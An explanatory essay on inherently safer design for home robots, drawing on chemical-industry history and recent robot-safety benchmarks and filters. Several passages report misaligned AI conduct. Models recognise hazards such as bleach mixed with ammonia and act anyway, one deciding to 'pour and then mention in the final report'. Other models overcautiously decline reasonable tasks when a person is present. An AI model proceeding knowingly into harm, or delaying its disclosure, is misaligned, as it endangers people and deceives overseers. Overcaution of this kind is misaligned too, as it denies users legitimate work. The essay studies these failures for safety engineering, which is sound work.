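# Inherently safer design for general-purpose robots whose usefulness and danger come from the same abilities

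## Hazards, robots and the idea of inherently safer design

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding devices or rules to control it. Chemical engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for plants that held large amounts of flammable and poisonous liquid. It also applies to machines, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose robots, which take open-ended instructions and do many kinds of physical tasks in ordinary surroundings, such as a home.

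A factory robot usually repeats one job, often behind a fence, whereas a general-purpose robot works within reach of people, and its maker cannot list in advance everything they will ask it to do. Much of what makes such a robot useful also makes it dangerous. An arm that can lift a full saucepan can knock a child over, and a hand that grips a kitchen knife firmly enough to cook with will grip it just as firmly when someone gets in the way. A robot programmed to refuse every request involving blades, heat or lifting could not cook. The designer therefore has to work out how much of the danger can be removed from the robot and its surroundings while leaving it able to do the work.

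One example is an imaginary home robot that cooks and tidies with a family around it. It moves on wheels and has two arms. Each arm has 10 kg of moving parts and a normal payload of 2 kg, roughly the weight of a saucepan holding a litre of soup. The jobs that matter most here are chopping vegetables, carrying a hot pan from the stove to the table, and handing a person a knife. The handover is the most awkward, because it ends only when the person is holding the knife.

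### From hazard to harm

In everyday English "hazard" and "risk" mean much the same. Safety engineers separate them, and for machines the usual definitions come from ISO 12100, the general machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the published edition, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Between them comes the hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and residual risk is whatever risk remains once the protective measures are in place. (The standard covers people only. A dog under the table falls outside it.)

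When the robot chops carrots, the knife is a hazard even if the kitchen is empty. A four-year-old coming up to the counter to watch creates a hazardous situation, although nothing has gone wrong yet. If a carrot then rolls and the arm follows it, moving the blade off the board, that is a hazardous event in the standard's terms. If the blade cuts the child's hand, the result is harm.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, breaks the probability of harm into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding the harm or limiting it. The four-year-old does badly on avoidance, which depends on reflexes, agility, awareness of the danger and experience with the machine. An adult who knows the robot may see the arm coming and step back. (The revision has been slow to settle. DIN's *Safety of machinery*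 (2026), a notice from the German standards body, gave the public until 14 September 2026 to comment on a draft.)

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, applied the same chain to robots that use a large language model to turn ordinary sentences into movements. In one of their examples, a user tells the robot to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. The coffee is the hazard, but the danger depends on facts the command leaves out, such as the daughter's age and what is on the floor. Obi and colleagues count a command as safe when carrying it out never puts the robot in a foreseeable hazardous situation. Read strictly, this definition leaves no safe way to hand someone a knife, because doing so brings a hand close to the blade. Offering the handle first lowers the risk considerably, but the person is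 still exposed to the hazard.

The standard's definition of a machine also fits the home robot poorly. Both versions define a machine as a set of linked parts "joined together for a specific application", which a bread slicer has and the home robot does not. This matters because a designer who follows ISO 12100 starts with the intended use (the tasks, users and places the maker names for the machine) and the misuse the maker can reasonably foresee, then looks for hazards within those limits. That search is short for a bread slicer but has no obvious end for a robot that will pick up whatever is in the kitchen drawer.

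### Flixborough and Bhopal

On Saturday 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists 28 workers killed and 36 injured on the site, and 53 reported injuries outside it. The toll would have been higher on a weekday, when the main office block would have been occupied. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd say the principal cause was the poor engineering of a bypass pipe, which carried the flow past where a cracked reactor had been.

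Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why there had been so much to leak. The plant oxidized cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, as a stage in making nylon. Kletz recalls in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that only 6% of the hydrocarbon reacted on each pass. The plant had to recover the other 94% and send it round again, which explains the size of the blast. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* describes these repeat trips as "free rides". Plants of this type also kept the liquid hot and under pressure, above its normal boiling point, so anything that escaped turned to vapour and spray.

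Kletz argued in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", that the best protection was to keep smaller amounts of hazardous material. According to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, he first called the approach "intrinsically safer" but changed it to "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain electrical equipment. He accepted that many processes would still need large inventories, but he objected that designers had used whatever quantity the process required without thinking about it. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, quotes the safety consultant Robin Turney, who recalls that engineers already understood why inventory and operating conditions mattered but had no concept that connected them.

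Flixborough was in one respect a weak argument for inherently safer design. Kletz himself conceded that reducing the inventory in that process is difficult, and the only company he mentions as having tried stopped its research when it found that the industry had spare capacity.

Bhopal was a far better example. In 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, and killed thousands of people. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the release at over 40 tons. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and consumed in a later one, and storing it in a tank between the two was convenient but not essential. If the plant had consumed the chemical as fast as it produced it, Kletz argues, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms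 from a broken pipe. Within a year many companies had reduced or abolished their stocks of hazardous intermediates, which suggests they had little need for them. The example was memorable because the plant could have eliminated the tank and still made pesticide.

A robot designer can likewise ask whether the work needs each dangerous feature. If an arm can swing three times as fast as any kitchen job requires, just because the motor in the catalogue was that fast, the extra speed is an unnecessary hazard, much like the tank at Bhopal. A knife's edge is also dangerous, but the robot needs it to cut food.

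### Four ways to avoid a hazard

Engineers now usually sort the methods of inherently safer design into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. (Kletz called minimizing "intensification" and moderating "attenuation", and both terms are still used.) Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, explains the four strategies with cases from the chemical industry, where he worked for the manufacturer Rohm and Haas.

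Minimizing means keeping less of the dangerous material or energy. A European company that used phosgene, a toxic gas, to make fine chemicals had to store many tons of it. The company developed a continuous process that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight into the next step, so none is stored. On the home robot, lighter arms would reduce the moving mass in any collision.

Substitution replaces something dangerous with something less dangerous. A public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of chlorine gas from cylinders. A robot could slice soft food with a plastic knife rather than a steel one.

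An engineer who moderates a hazard keeps the substance but uses it in a milder form or under milder conditions. Hendershot describes a neutralization process that switched from pure ammonia to a 28% solution in water. The change cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel downwind from a leak by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak. The robot could let a pan of soup cool to well below boiling before carrying it across the room.

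Simplifying removes unnecessary complexity that gives people or machines more chances to make mistakes. One company that made methyl acetate cut its major equipment from ten pieces to three by running the reaction and distillation in the same column. This also eliminated many pipes, flanges and instruments. If a drawer in the robot's kitchen holds only one knife, the robot can't pick the wrong knife from it.

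These measures reduce the robot's usefulness by very different amounts. Keeping only one knife in the drawer barely reduces it, and letting hot soup cool delays the robot by only a few minutes. The robot can still slice a banana with a plastic knife, but it can't cut a raw squash with one.

### What cuts grass also cuts feet

Hendershot also divides safety measures into four classes, and a rotary lawn mower illustrates all of them. The hazard is a sharp metal blade that spins at high speed.

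An inherent measure eliminates the hazard, or reduces it until its consequences are tolerable. A passive control leaves the hazard in place and protects people without any sensing or moving parts. The mower's deck, for example, covers the blade and keeps hands and feet away. An active control has to detect a condition and respond to it, like the "dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A procedural control depends on people following rules, training or warnings. Hendershot's example is training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses. He ranks the classes in this order, from most to least reliable, but says the order holds "usually (but not always)".

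A mower's blade remains hazardous however well the deck and switch are designed, because an edge too blunt to hurt a foot would be too blunt to mow with. Hendershot makes the general point in CEP using gasoline, which is worth producing because of the same property that makes it hazardous, so the engineer has to rely on controlling the hazard. ISO allows for this problem by requiring that the parts of a machine people can touch have no sharp edges "in so far as their purpose allows", and a kitchen knife's purpose requires a sharp edge.

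Hendershot's inherently safer alternative to the mower is the string trimmer, which cuts with a spinning plastic line instead of a blade. He also proposes sheep or goats, but admits that animals bring their own safety problems. Grass is much weaker than a foot, so a light, flexible line can carry enough energy to cut the grass but far too little to sever a toe. The line can still whip bare skin and fling stones, and the trimmer is impractical for a large lawn. For this kind of reason, Hendershot insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard.

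By analogy with the trimmer, a robot's designers could look for jobs that need much less force, heat or sharpness than it takes to injure someone. Picking up toys is such a job, and an arm that did nothing else could be very weak. Chopping raw carrots is less suitable, because any knife that can cut a carrot can also cut skin.

### Two other rankings

Hendershot's classes are one version of the hierarchy of controls, a ranking that puts removing the hazard first and relying on people's behaviour last. The version best known in workplaces comes from NIOSH, the US government's institute for occupational safety. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists its five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and personal protective equipment. ISO 12100 has three steps, in which the designer starts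 with inherently safe design, adds guards and protective devices where that is not enough, and finally supplies "information for use", meaning instructions and warnings about the remaining risk.

The mower's measures fall into the three schemes as follows.

| Measure | Hendershot | NIOSH levels | ISO 12100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| String trimmer in place of a blade | Inherent | Substitution | Step 1: inherently safe design |
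| Deck over the blade | Passive | Engineering control | Step 2: guard |
| Dead-man switch | Active | Engineering control | Step 2: protective device |
| Operator training | Procedural | Administrative control | Step 3, as advice in the manual |
| Steel-toed shoes | Procedural | Personal protective equipment | Step 3, as advice in the manual |

NIOSH separates eliminating a hazard from replacing it with a milder one, while Hendershot and ISO treat both as the same kind of measure. More important for robots, Hendershot separates fixed barriers from sensor-driven stops, while NIOSH and ISO each put them on one level. A fixed barrier such as a mower deck has no sensor to fail, but a camera meant to stop a robot's arm can miss a child in poor light, and a robot that moves around a house will depend on many cameras.

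The two lists end differently because they are written for different audiences. NIOSH addresses employers, who can train and supervise their staff and issue gloves. ISO addresses designers, so its third step ends with telling the user what to do, and the user is responsible for training, supervision and protective equipment. Households don't usually run safety training for young children or give guests cut-resistant gloves, so the designer of a home robot can expect little from procedural controls.

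### A speed limit in software and a speed limit in the motor

The schemes differ most over speed limits, such as a maximum speed for a robot's arms. CDC classes adjusting a production line's speed as an administrative control, near the bottom of its ranking. The ISO draft classes limiting the mass or velocity of moving parts, and hence their kinetic energy, as inherently safe design, at the top. But under the same draft, inherently safe design works without protective devices, and one of the draft's examples of a protective device is one that keeps a machine from exceeding a speed limit.

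These entries are compatible because the class depends on what limits the speed. If the family has to remember to select a slow mode, the control is procedural. A speed limit enforced by software is an active control, because a sensor has to measure the joint's speed, a program has to compare the reading with the limit, and the controller has to cut the power if the limit is exceeded. A motor too weak to exceed the limit is an inherent measure, because the arm cannot go any faster and nothing has to detect its speed.

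In CEP, Hendershot describes the classes as regions on a spectrum, and says it hardly matters whether a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is called inherent or passive. That seems right for thick steel, but labelling a speed limit is useful because the designer can see from the label what has to keep working. Kletz sorts fire protection in this way. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and its valves may not open. Insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn avoids both problems.

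A software limit can fail in more ways than a valve can, because a bug, a faulty sensor or an update that changes one number can disable it. The ISO draft lists software errors, security breaches and the unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the reasons a machine may malfunction. It also moves the requirements for control systems from the chapter on inherently safe design, where the 2010 edition had them, to the chapter on safeguarding. A designer using the 2010 edition could classify a well-built software limit under step 1. Under the draft it belongs in step 2, which fits Hendershot's classes better.

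The weak motor limits only how fast it can drive the arm, so an arm that loses its brakes can still fall faster than that. The motor must also be strong enough to hold up the arm and a 2 kg load. Gears help by trading speed for turning force, so a slow arm can still lift the saucepan. But the same gears let a small motor press harder, so an arm too slow to hurt anyone by hitting them may still be strong enough to crush a hand against the counter.

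## Deciding which hazards an instruction filter can handle

An instruction filter is software that judges a requested task or a proposed action and blocks it if it seems dangerous. It is an active control in Hendershot's classes. Filters appeal to designers because they don't add weight to the robot or reduce its strength. But a filter would not stop an arm from crushing a hand against the counter while wiping up a spill, because the request itself is harmless.

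### Where the danger lies

Before relying on a filter, the designer should sort the robot's hazards by whether the danger comes from the robot's moving body, the tool it holds, its surroundings, or the purpose of the person giving the order. To identify the source, the designer can picture the accident and change one detail at a time. If the arm would still hurt someone with an empty gripper, the danger comes from the body. If replacing the knife with a wooden spoon would make the same movement harmless, it comes from the tool. If the movement would hurt nobody with different objects or people nearby, it comes from the surroundings. If the harm depends entirely on why the person wants the task done, it comes from the purpose. Some hazards have more than one source, such as a pan of hot soup, which is dangerous both in the gripper and on the stove.

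Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe a robot told to "clean the kitchen". The user assumes, without saying so, that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia, which would produce a toxic gas. Both are ordinary cleaning products, and mixing them takes little strength. The paper's other examples take just as little. A robot could leave a blanket on a space heater, turn off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance, or hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. An arm too weak to bruise anyone could do all of these, so even strict force limits would not prevent such hazards.

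Hazards of purpose can require just as little force. Sinha and colleagues describe a range of misuse. At one end, a user tests whether the robot will carry out a mildly unsafe request, and at the other, an attacker plans targeted damage. Some people will deliberately try to get round a filter, and the designer should assume that some will succeed.

Their taxonomy divides risks into contextual hazards, which depend on the situation; misalignment, in which the robot violates people's values even though the user meant well; and adversarial actors, who misuse or attack the robot. This sorts risks mainly by what goes wrong, but a designer choosing between software and hardware needs to know where the danger is. In one of their examples of misalignment, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes it because of a fault in its grip.

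Sinha and colleagues also point out that context-dependent hazards tend to cause harm later. A blanket on a heater may take a long time to catch fire, which leaves time to notice it. Hazards from the robot's own body act much faster. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, includes a run in which the arm completes its task but the contact force jumps above the limit and drops back within a single control step. A filter that checked only the instruction and the outcome would not block this run, because both were fine.

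Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a robot needs both software that checks physical constraints and a model that reasons about context, because the software cannot work out when handing over a knife is dangerous and the model cannot act fast enough to prevent a collision.

### One motion, two outcomes

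A filter cannot rely only on a list of forbidden movements, because the same movement can be useful or harmful. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pairs of scenes that require the same skill, such as placing, pouring or inserting, but where only one scene has a dangerous result. For example, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a hot cooktop, or hands a baby either a toy or a knife.

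They then trained robot control models on the safe tasks only. On a real arm, one of these models completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In the tasks that involved handing something to a baby (represented by a soft mannequin), the figures were 89% and 82%. The robot had learned to hand over objects from the safe tasks, and it could use the same skill to hand over hazardous objects when instructed to.

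A filter can tell the two scenes apart only if it can identify each object and its contents, who is present, how old they are, and where their hands are. It also needs a record of earlier events, because a pan that has just come off the stove can look the same as a cold one, and a second sleeping pill is dangerous only because the person has already taken one.

Cameras give a filter part of the information it needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain, so a filter may not detect that a pan is slipping. Sinha and colleagues add that a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

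Chen and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model as a filter, giving it the instruction and the camera image. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but only 73% of the chemical ones and none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also blocked a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. When given only the instruction, the filter caught more hazards overall (92% versus 83%) but blocked more harmless tasks (25% versus 14%). The image mostly helped it recognise when an alarming instruction was harmless.

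A model that recognises a hazard may still go ahead. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, asked models controlling a real two-armed robot to pour two containers labelled ammonia and bleach into one cup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of the 22 trials in which it steered the grippers, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour anyway. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard, and found that in 73% of the unsafe runs the model had flagged the hazard before acting. One model correctly noted that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, but decided, "I'll pour and then mention in the final report".

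A separate check can help because it assesses whether the goal is a good one, which a model controlling an arm doesn't have to do when choosing its next movement. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small arm with instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials. Grover then showed it the opening camera images from those trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It refused all 15 times and approved all 15 harmless versions. The check may work less well in harder cases, because the harm in these tasks was common knowledge and the instruction named the dangerous place.

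### Three points at which to check

A filter can check the task before it starts, each action before the arm moves, and any step that the robot can't take back.

Grover's question belongs to the first kind. It adds only one call to the model, but it covers only what is visible at the start. If a child comes into the kitchen a minute later, the answer may be out of date. At this stage, Obi and colleagues' filter can authorize the task, reject it, or defer and ask the user for a missing fact, such as what is in a bottle. Deferring is useful only in moderation. On their benchmark, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, deferred on 48% of the safe tasks when they used it as the filter, while their own more structured system deferred on about 5%.

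A check before each action can catch an unsafe way of doing a harmless task. If someone asks for a cup of water and the robot plans to carry it over a laptop, the filter should reject that route and let the robot find another.

The last check comes just before a step with lasting consequences, such as opening the gripper or pouring. A long movement may be safe when it begins and unsafe by the time the robot lets go. In a knife handover, the last check is whether the person is holding the handle.

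Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built a filter with all three checks, which they call gates. The AI model that plans the robot's movements proposes a step, and a second, faster model uses the current camera images to score the step's safety from 0 to 1. The step goes ahead only if its score is above a threshold of 0.5 for tasks and actions, or 0.3 for irreversible steps. Only the task gate can end a task. If either of the other gates rejects a step, the planner has to propose a different one or stop.

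LEASH also gives the planner and the gates the same written safety policy of 13 rules, such as keeping blades away from people and remembering allergies. The planners without LEASH had no such policy, which makes the results below harder to interpret. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and OpenAI's two stronger planners, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused the rest themselves. The written rules may therefore explain some of the effect credited to the filter, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules without the gates.

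Slow review limits what such a filter can do. The default reviewing model takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per decision, long enough for a child to walk across a small kitchen. The last gate also covers only pouring and opening the gripper, so nothing checks whether someone has stepped into the robot's path during a long movement.

### What filtering achieved

To test LEASH, Zhu and colleagues wrote a benchmark called RoboRisk, with 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. Some tasks are harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in water, and the robot should refuse them. Others are reasonable but need a safer plan than the obvious one. In a third group, the situation changes partway through, such as when a hand reaches into the basket where the robot is about to put a knife. The remaining tasks test whether the robot ignores instructions that did not come from the user, and whether it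 remembers earlier facts.

The harm rate is the share of runs that caused harm or came close to it. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counts, even if the knife never falls. The safe success rate is the share of runs that met the task's goal without harm. A harmless run that left the task unfinished counts towards neither.

The six models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google and Grok 4.7 from xAI. Four of the models ran in simulation, three times per task, and five ran on the physical arm, once per task. Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Gemini in simulation to 76.92% for Grok on the physical arm. Each cell in the table gives the harm rate without LEASH, then with it.

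| Model | Harm, simulation | Safe success, simulation | Harm, physical | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0.00% | 78.99% → 80.80% | 15.38% → 0.00% | 69.23% → 84.62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% | 38.46% → 0.00% | 46.15% → 84.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% | not run | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% | 15.38% → 0.00% | 61.54% → 84.62% |
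| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 23.08% → 0.00% | 53.85% → 84.62% |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 76.92% → 38.46% | 23.08% → 53.85% |

Harm fell for every model and safe success rose, though runs took about 2% longer for Astra and Sol. On this reading, filtering made the robots much safer without making them less useful.

Safe success slightly overstates usefulness, though, because it counts refusing or stopping as a success in tasks where that is the right answer. A better measure uses only the 144 simulated runs per model in which the robot had to complete something. In these runs, safe successes went from 102 to 96 for Astra, 88 to 89 for Sol, 42 to 43 for Luna and 93 to 106 for Gemini. These results still support the favourable reading, although Astra's small overall gain came entirely from refusing and stopping more often.

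Grok and Luna remained dangerous under the filter, partly because they moved badly. Grok struck the tabletop and a camera on the arm, and Luna collided with people in simulation. These hazards come from the movement of the robot's body, so no judgement about the task would have prevented them. The other models had no recorded harm on the physical arm, but each had only 13 runs there, too few to show that harm is rare.

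### A cleaver, a knife and a hand

With LEASH, the four better models all scored 84.62% (11 of 13 tasks) on the physical arm, and all failed the same two tasks. One was to put a cleaver in a basket when a person's hand lay on the direct path. The other was to hand over a small knife by setting it down on the table, close to the person's hand.

None of these four models completed either task safely, with or without LEASH, but they also did no harm in these runs. Without the filter, they declined and never moved the arm. With it, they got as far as lifting the arm or putting the knife down well away from the hand in a few runs. The blades were silicone and the person was a mannequin, but nobody told the models. These were the most relevant tasks in the set for a robot meant to cook with a family around it, and a reader can't see the failure in the filter's good overall figures.

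The Dream API, a commercial service that controls two-armed robots, shows the same caution in an extreme form. On an adapted set of 13 simulated tasks, without LEASH, it caused no harm and had a safe success rate of 28.2%, or 11 of 39 runs. It finished no useful jobs. Nine of the successes were on tasks it should have refused, and the other two were on tasks where the right response was to stop.

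One explanation is that the task's usefulness can't be separated from its danger, because the knife has to be sharp and has to end up near a hand. The other is that the task can be done safely enough, but current models are bad at assessing it.

Several results support the second explanation. In simulation without a filter, Astra moved blades and heavy objects past a forearm safely in 16 of 18 runs and handed over sharp tools safely in 14 of 18. On the physical arm, the models gave camera accuracy and calibration as their reasons for declining when asked. But when Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once, with the same cameras and calibration. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious when a person is present, and they call this difference between simulation and the physical arm the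 Human-Presence Gap.

The choice of reviewing model also made a large difference. In the simulated tasks that needed a safer plan, LEASH with its default reviewer eliminated all 20 of Astra's harmful runs, but most of them became unfinished jobs, and the number of jobs done safely rose only from 36 to 38 out of 63. With a slower and more accurate reviewer, Astra completed 55 of the 63 safely, again with no harmful runs. The planner and the tasks were the same, so most of the unfinished jobs had a safe solution that the default reviewer did not help Astra reach.

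Alt found something similar in scenes that offered a safe way to do the job. Astra, controlling a simulated arm, never acted unsafely in these scenes, but it took the safe route in only 16% of runs and declined or asked a question in the other 84%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the safe route in 53% and acted unsafely in 3%. A robot can evidently be much more useful than Astra was while acting unsafely only slightly more often, though 3% would still be far too high in a home.

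Training can also separate safe tasks from hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues included examples of backing away from unsafe instructions when they trained their model. On the real arm, its rate of completing hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks barely changed (46.0% to 47.4%). In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked alike, including handing things to a baby.

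But this evidence is weaker for blades near hands than for the other hazards. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, the robot should either do the whole task or refuse it. A knife handover is a task the robot should do, but it remains dangerous until it is over. The phone test is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. A two-centimetre slip matters little beside a phone but a great deal beside a finger, so a careful person with an unsteady hand would also accept the first job and decline the second. The simulated runs went well, but they left out much of what makes a real handover difficult, such as a person who reaches early.

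For hazards in the surroundings, the obstacle is mostly poor judgement, so better filters should let robots do more with less harm. Better judgement would also make knife handovers more common and less risky, but the robot would still be holding a sharp edge near someone's fingers, and its arm does not always go exactly where the planner sends it.

### What to leave to the filter

Many hazards need both a physical limit and a filter, and the designer can check each hazard for both needs. If the hazard could still hurt someone even with a filter that never made a mistake, the robot needs a physical limit, such as a cap on force or a safer way of holding the blade. If it could still hurt someone even with a robot as weak, slow and blunt as its work allows, the robot needs a filter.

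A third question is whether the filter can detect the danger in time to act. If it can't, the designer should add a physical measure, even if a perfect filter would have been enough. The answers for the home robot are roughly as follows.

| Hazard | Where it lies | Dangerous with a perfect filter? | Dangerous with a weak, blunt robot? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm swings into a child | Body | Yes | Hardly | Physical limit |
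| Hand caught between arm and counter | Body | Yes | Hardly | Physical limit |
| Knife near someone's hand | Tool | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Pan of hot soup | Tool and surroundings | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Blanket on a space heater | Surroundings | No | Yes | Filter |
| Uncut blueberry for a one-year-old | Surroundings | No | Yes | Filter |
| Bleach mixed with ammonia | Surroundings | No | Yes | Filter if it can identify both liquids, otherwise both |
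| Order meant to injure someone | Purpose | No | Yes | Both, because the purpose may be hidden |

"Hardly" is right only if the arm can be made weak and slow enough, which depends on numbers the designer still has to work out. The entry for bleach depends on the household. A family that keeps no ammonia in the house doesn't need the filter to catch this hazard. In a house with both products, a filter may read the labels on two new bottles, but it will struggle if someone has poured one of the products into an unmarked spray bottle. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of chemical hazards even in prepared scenes.

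## Deciding which controls to try first

A designer who decides that a hazard needs a physical measure can usually choose from several. A robot carrying a pan of hot soup, for example, could let the soup cool first, use a pan with a locking lid, stop when someone steps into its path, or rely on the family to keep out of the way. The hierarchy of controls ranks these options in that order, from most to least preferred.

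### Working down the list

The designer starts at the top of the hierarchy and writes down each option, whether to adopt it and, if not, why not. The designer keeps looking after finding one good measure, because another may reduce the remaining risk. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, describes similar guidance from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, which recommends brainstorming controls at every level and combining several when design alone cannot make the risk acceptable. For the soup, the record might look like this.

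| Class | Option | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Serve at the stove, so the robot never carries the pan | Reject | The family wants the pan on the table |
| Inherent | Let the soup cool before carrying it | Adopt | Costs only a few minutes |
| Passive | Use a pan with a locking lid | Adopt | Prevents most spills, though the metal can still burn |
| Active | Stop when someone comes close | Adopt | Protects a child who runs up, if the camera detects the child in time |
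| Procedural | Ask the family to keep clear | Adopt, but do not count on it | A four-year-old will forget |

Writing the reasons down shows how weak some of them are. Serving at the stove would eliminate the journey, and the only objection is a preference that another family might not share. The record also helps the designer combine measures. For example, soup slops when a pan stops abruptly, so the locked lid makes the emergency stop safer.

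Many organizations work through the hierarchy of controls in reverse, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Rethinking the Hierarchy of Controls*. They start with protective equipment such as gloves because they can introduce it quickly without interrupting production.

### Effective, reliable and fair

The advice to start at the top of the hierarchy rests on three claims: higher controls prevent more harm, fail less often, and require less from the person at risk. A control can do well on one of these and badly on another, though people often treat them as a single claim.

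How much a control achieves depends on how much harm it prevents when it works and on how often it works. Suppose a cut-resistant glove prevents 90% of cuts, but people wear it only half the time. If cuts are equally likely with and without it, the glove prevents 45% of them overall (0.9 × 0.5). A blade guard that prevents only 60% of cuts but never comes off does better, even though the glove is the better protection for anyone who wears it. (These figures are invented.)

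Gloves, training and warnings are also less fair than guards, because they leave the person who could get hurt to do the work of staying safe, and often to take the blame as well. This would be true even if gloves worked as well as guards.

Occupational Health & Safety gives an example in which all three claims favor the same control. Mail workers kept cutting their hands on the sharp edges of deep mailboxes and sorting bins. Their employer first required heavy gloves, but these made sorting clumsy, and the workers wore them inconsistently. A simple pusher tool then let them move items without reaching in. The article says the tool eliminated the hazard at its source, but the edges were still sharp, and the tool only kept hands away from them. It also made the job easier, so workers had little reason to avoid using it.

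A control can also be effective and reliable without lightening the burden on workers. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) describes a Norwegian metalworking site that made eye protection compulsory and fired workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still there ten years later. Protective equipment is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but here it was very effective and the threat of dismissal made it reliable, though it did nothing to lighten the workers' burden. A robot's maker cannot copy this method because the people at risk may include a young child standing too close to the stove, who cannot be dismissed for ignoring warnings.

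### What 100 studies of workplace accidents found

The Norwegian case is one of many in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues, the broadest test of the ranking. They searched for research published up to July 2015 and included 100 studies of 120 interventions. Of the studies, 16 were randomized trials, 30 compared injuries before and after a change with a control group, and 54 tracked injuries over time, often with no separate comparison group.

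The table shows the main pooled results. An odds ratio compares the odds of injury with and without a measure, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means the measure halved the odds. If the 95% interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

| Intervention | Follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with controls | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
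| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Randomized | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Teaching and education | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with controls | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with controls | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | 1 to 3 years | Before and after, with controls | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Enforcement of safety laws | 1 to 3 years | Randomized | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
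| Several measures, aimed at both workers and workplace | Up to 1 year | Before and after, with controls | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Several measures, aimed at both workers and workplace | Up to 1 year | Randomized | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls, in which they include elimination and substitution, reduce injuries more than other approaches do. They add that training is still necessary but achieves little by itself.

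Some of the most persuasive evidence comes from comparisons within one trade. In West Virginia logging, the odds ratio was 0.27 for companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines, and 1.00 for a state programme of site visits, incentives and eight hours of training.

In hospital studies, safer devices prevented more injuries when staff could not avoid using them. In two studies, needlestick injuries fell by 80% and 51% after hospitals trained staff to use safer needles and then removed the old ones. Injuries fell by only 22% at a Texas hospital that left the old devices within reach. Equipment for lifting patients made no difference at one medical centre, where staff seldom used it. A family that buys a safer knife for its robot should therefore also remove the old one.

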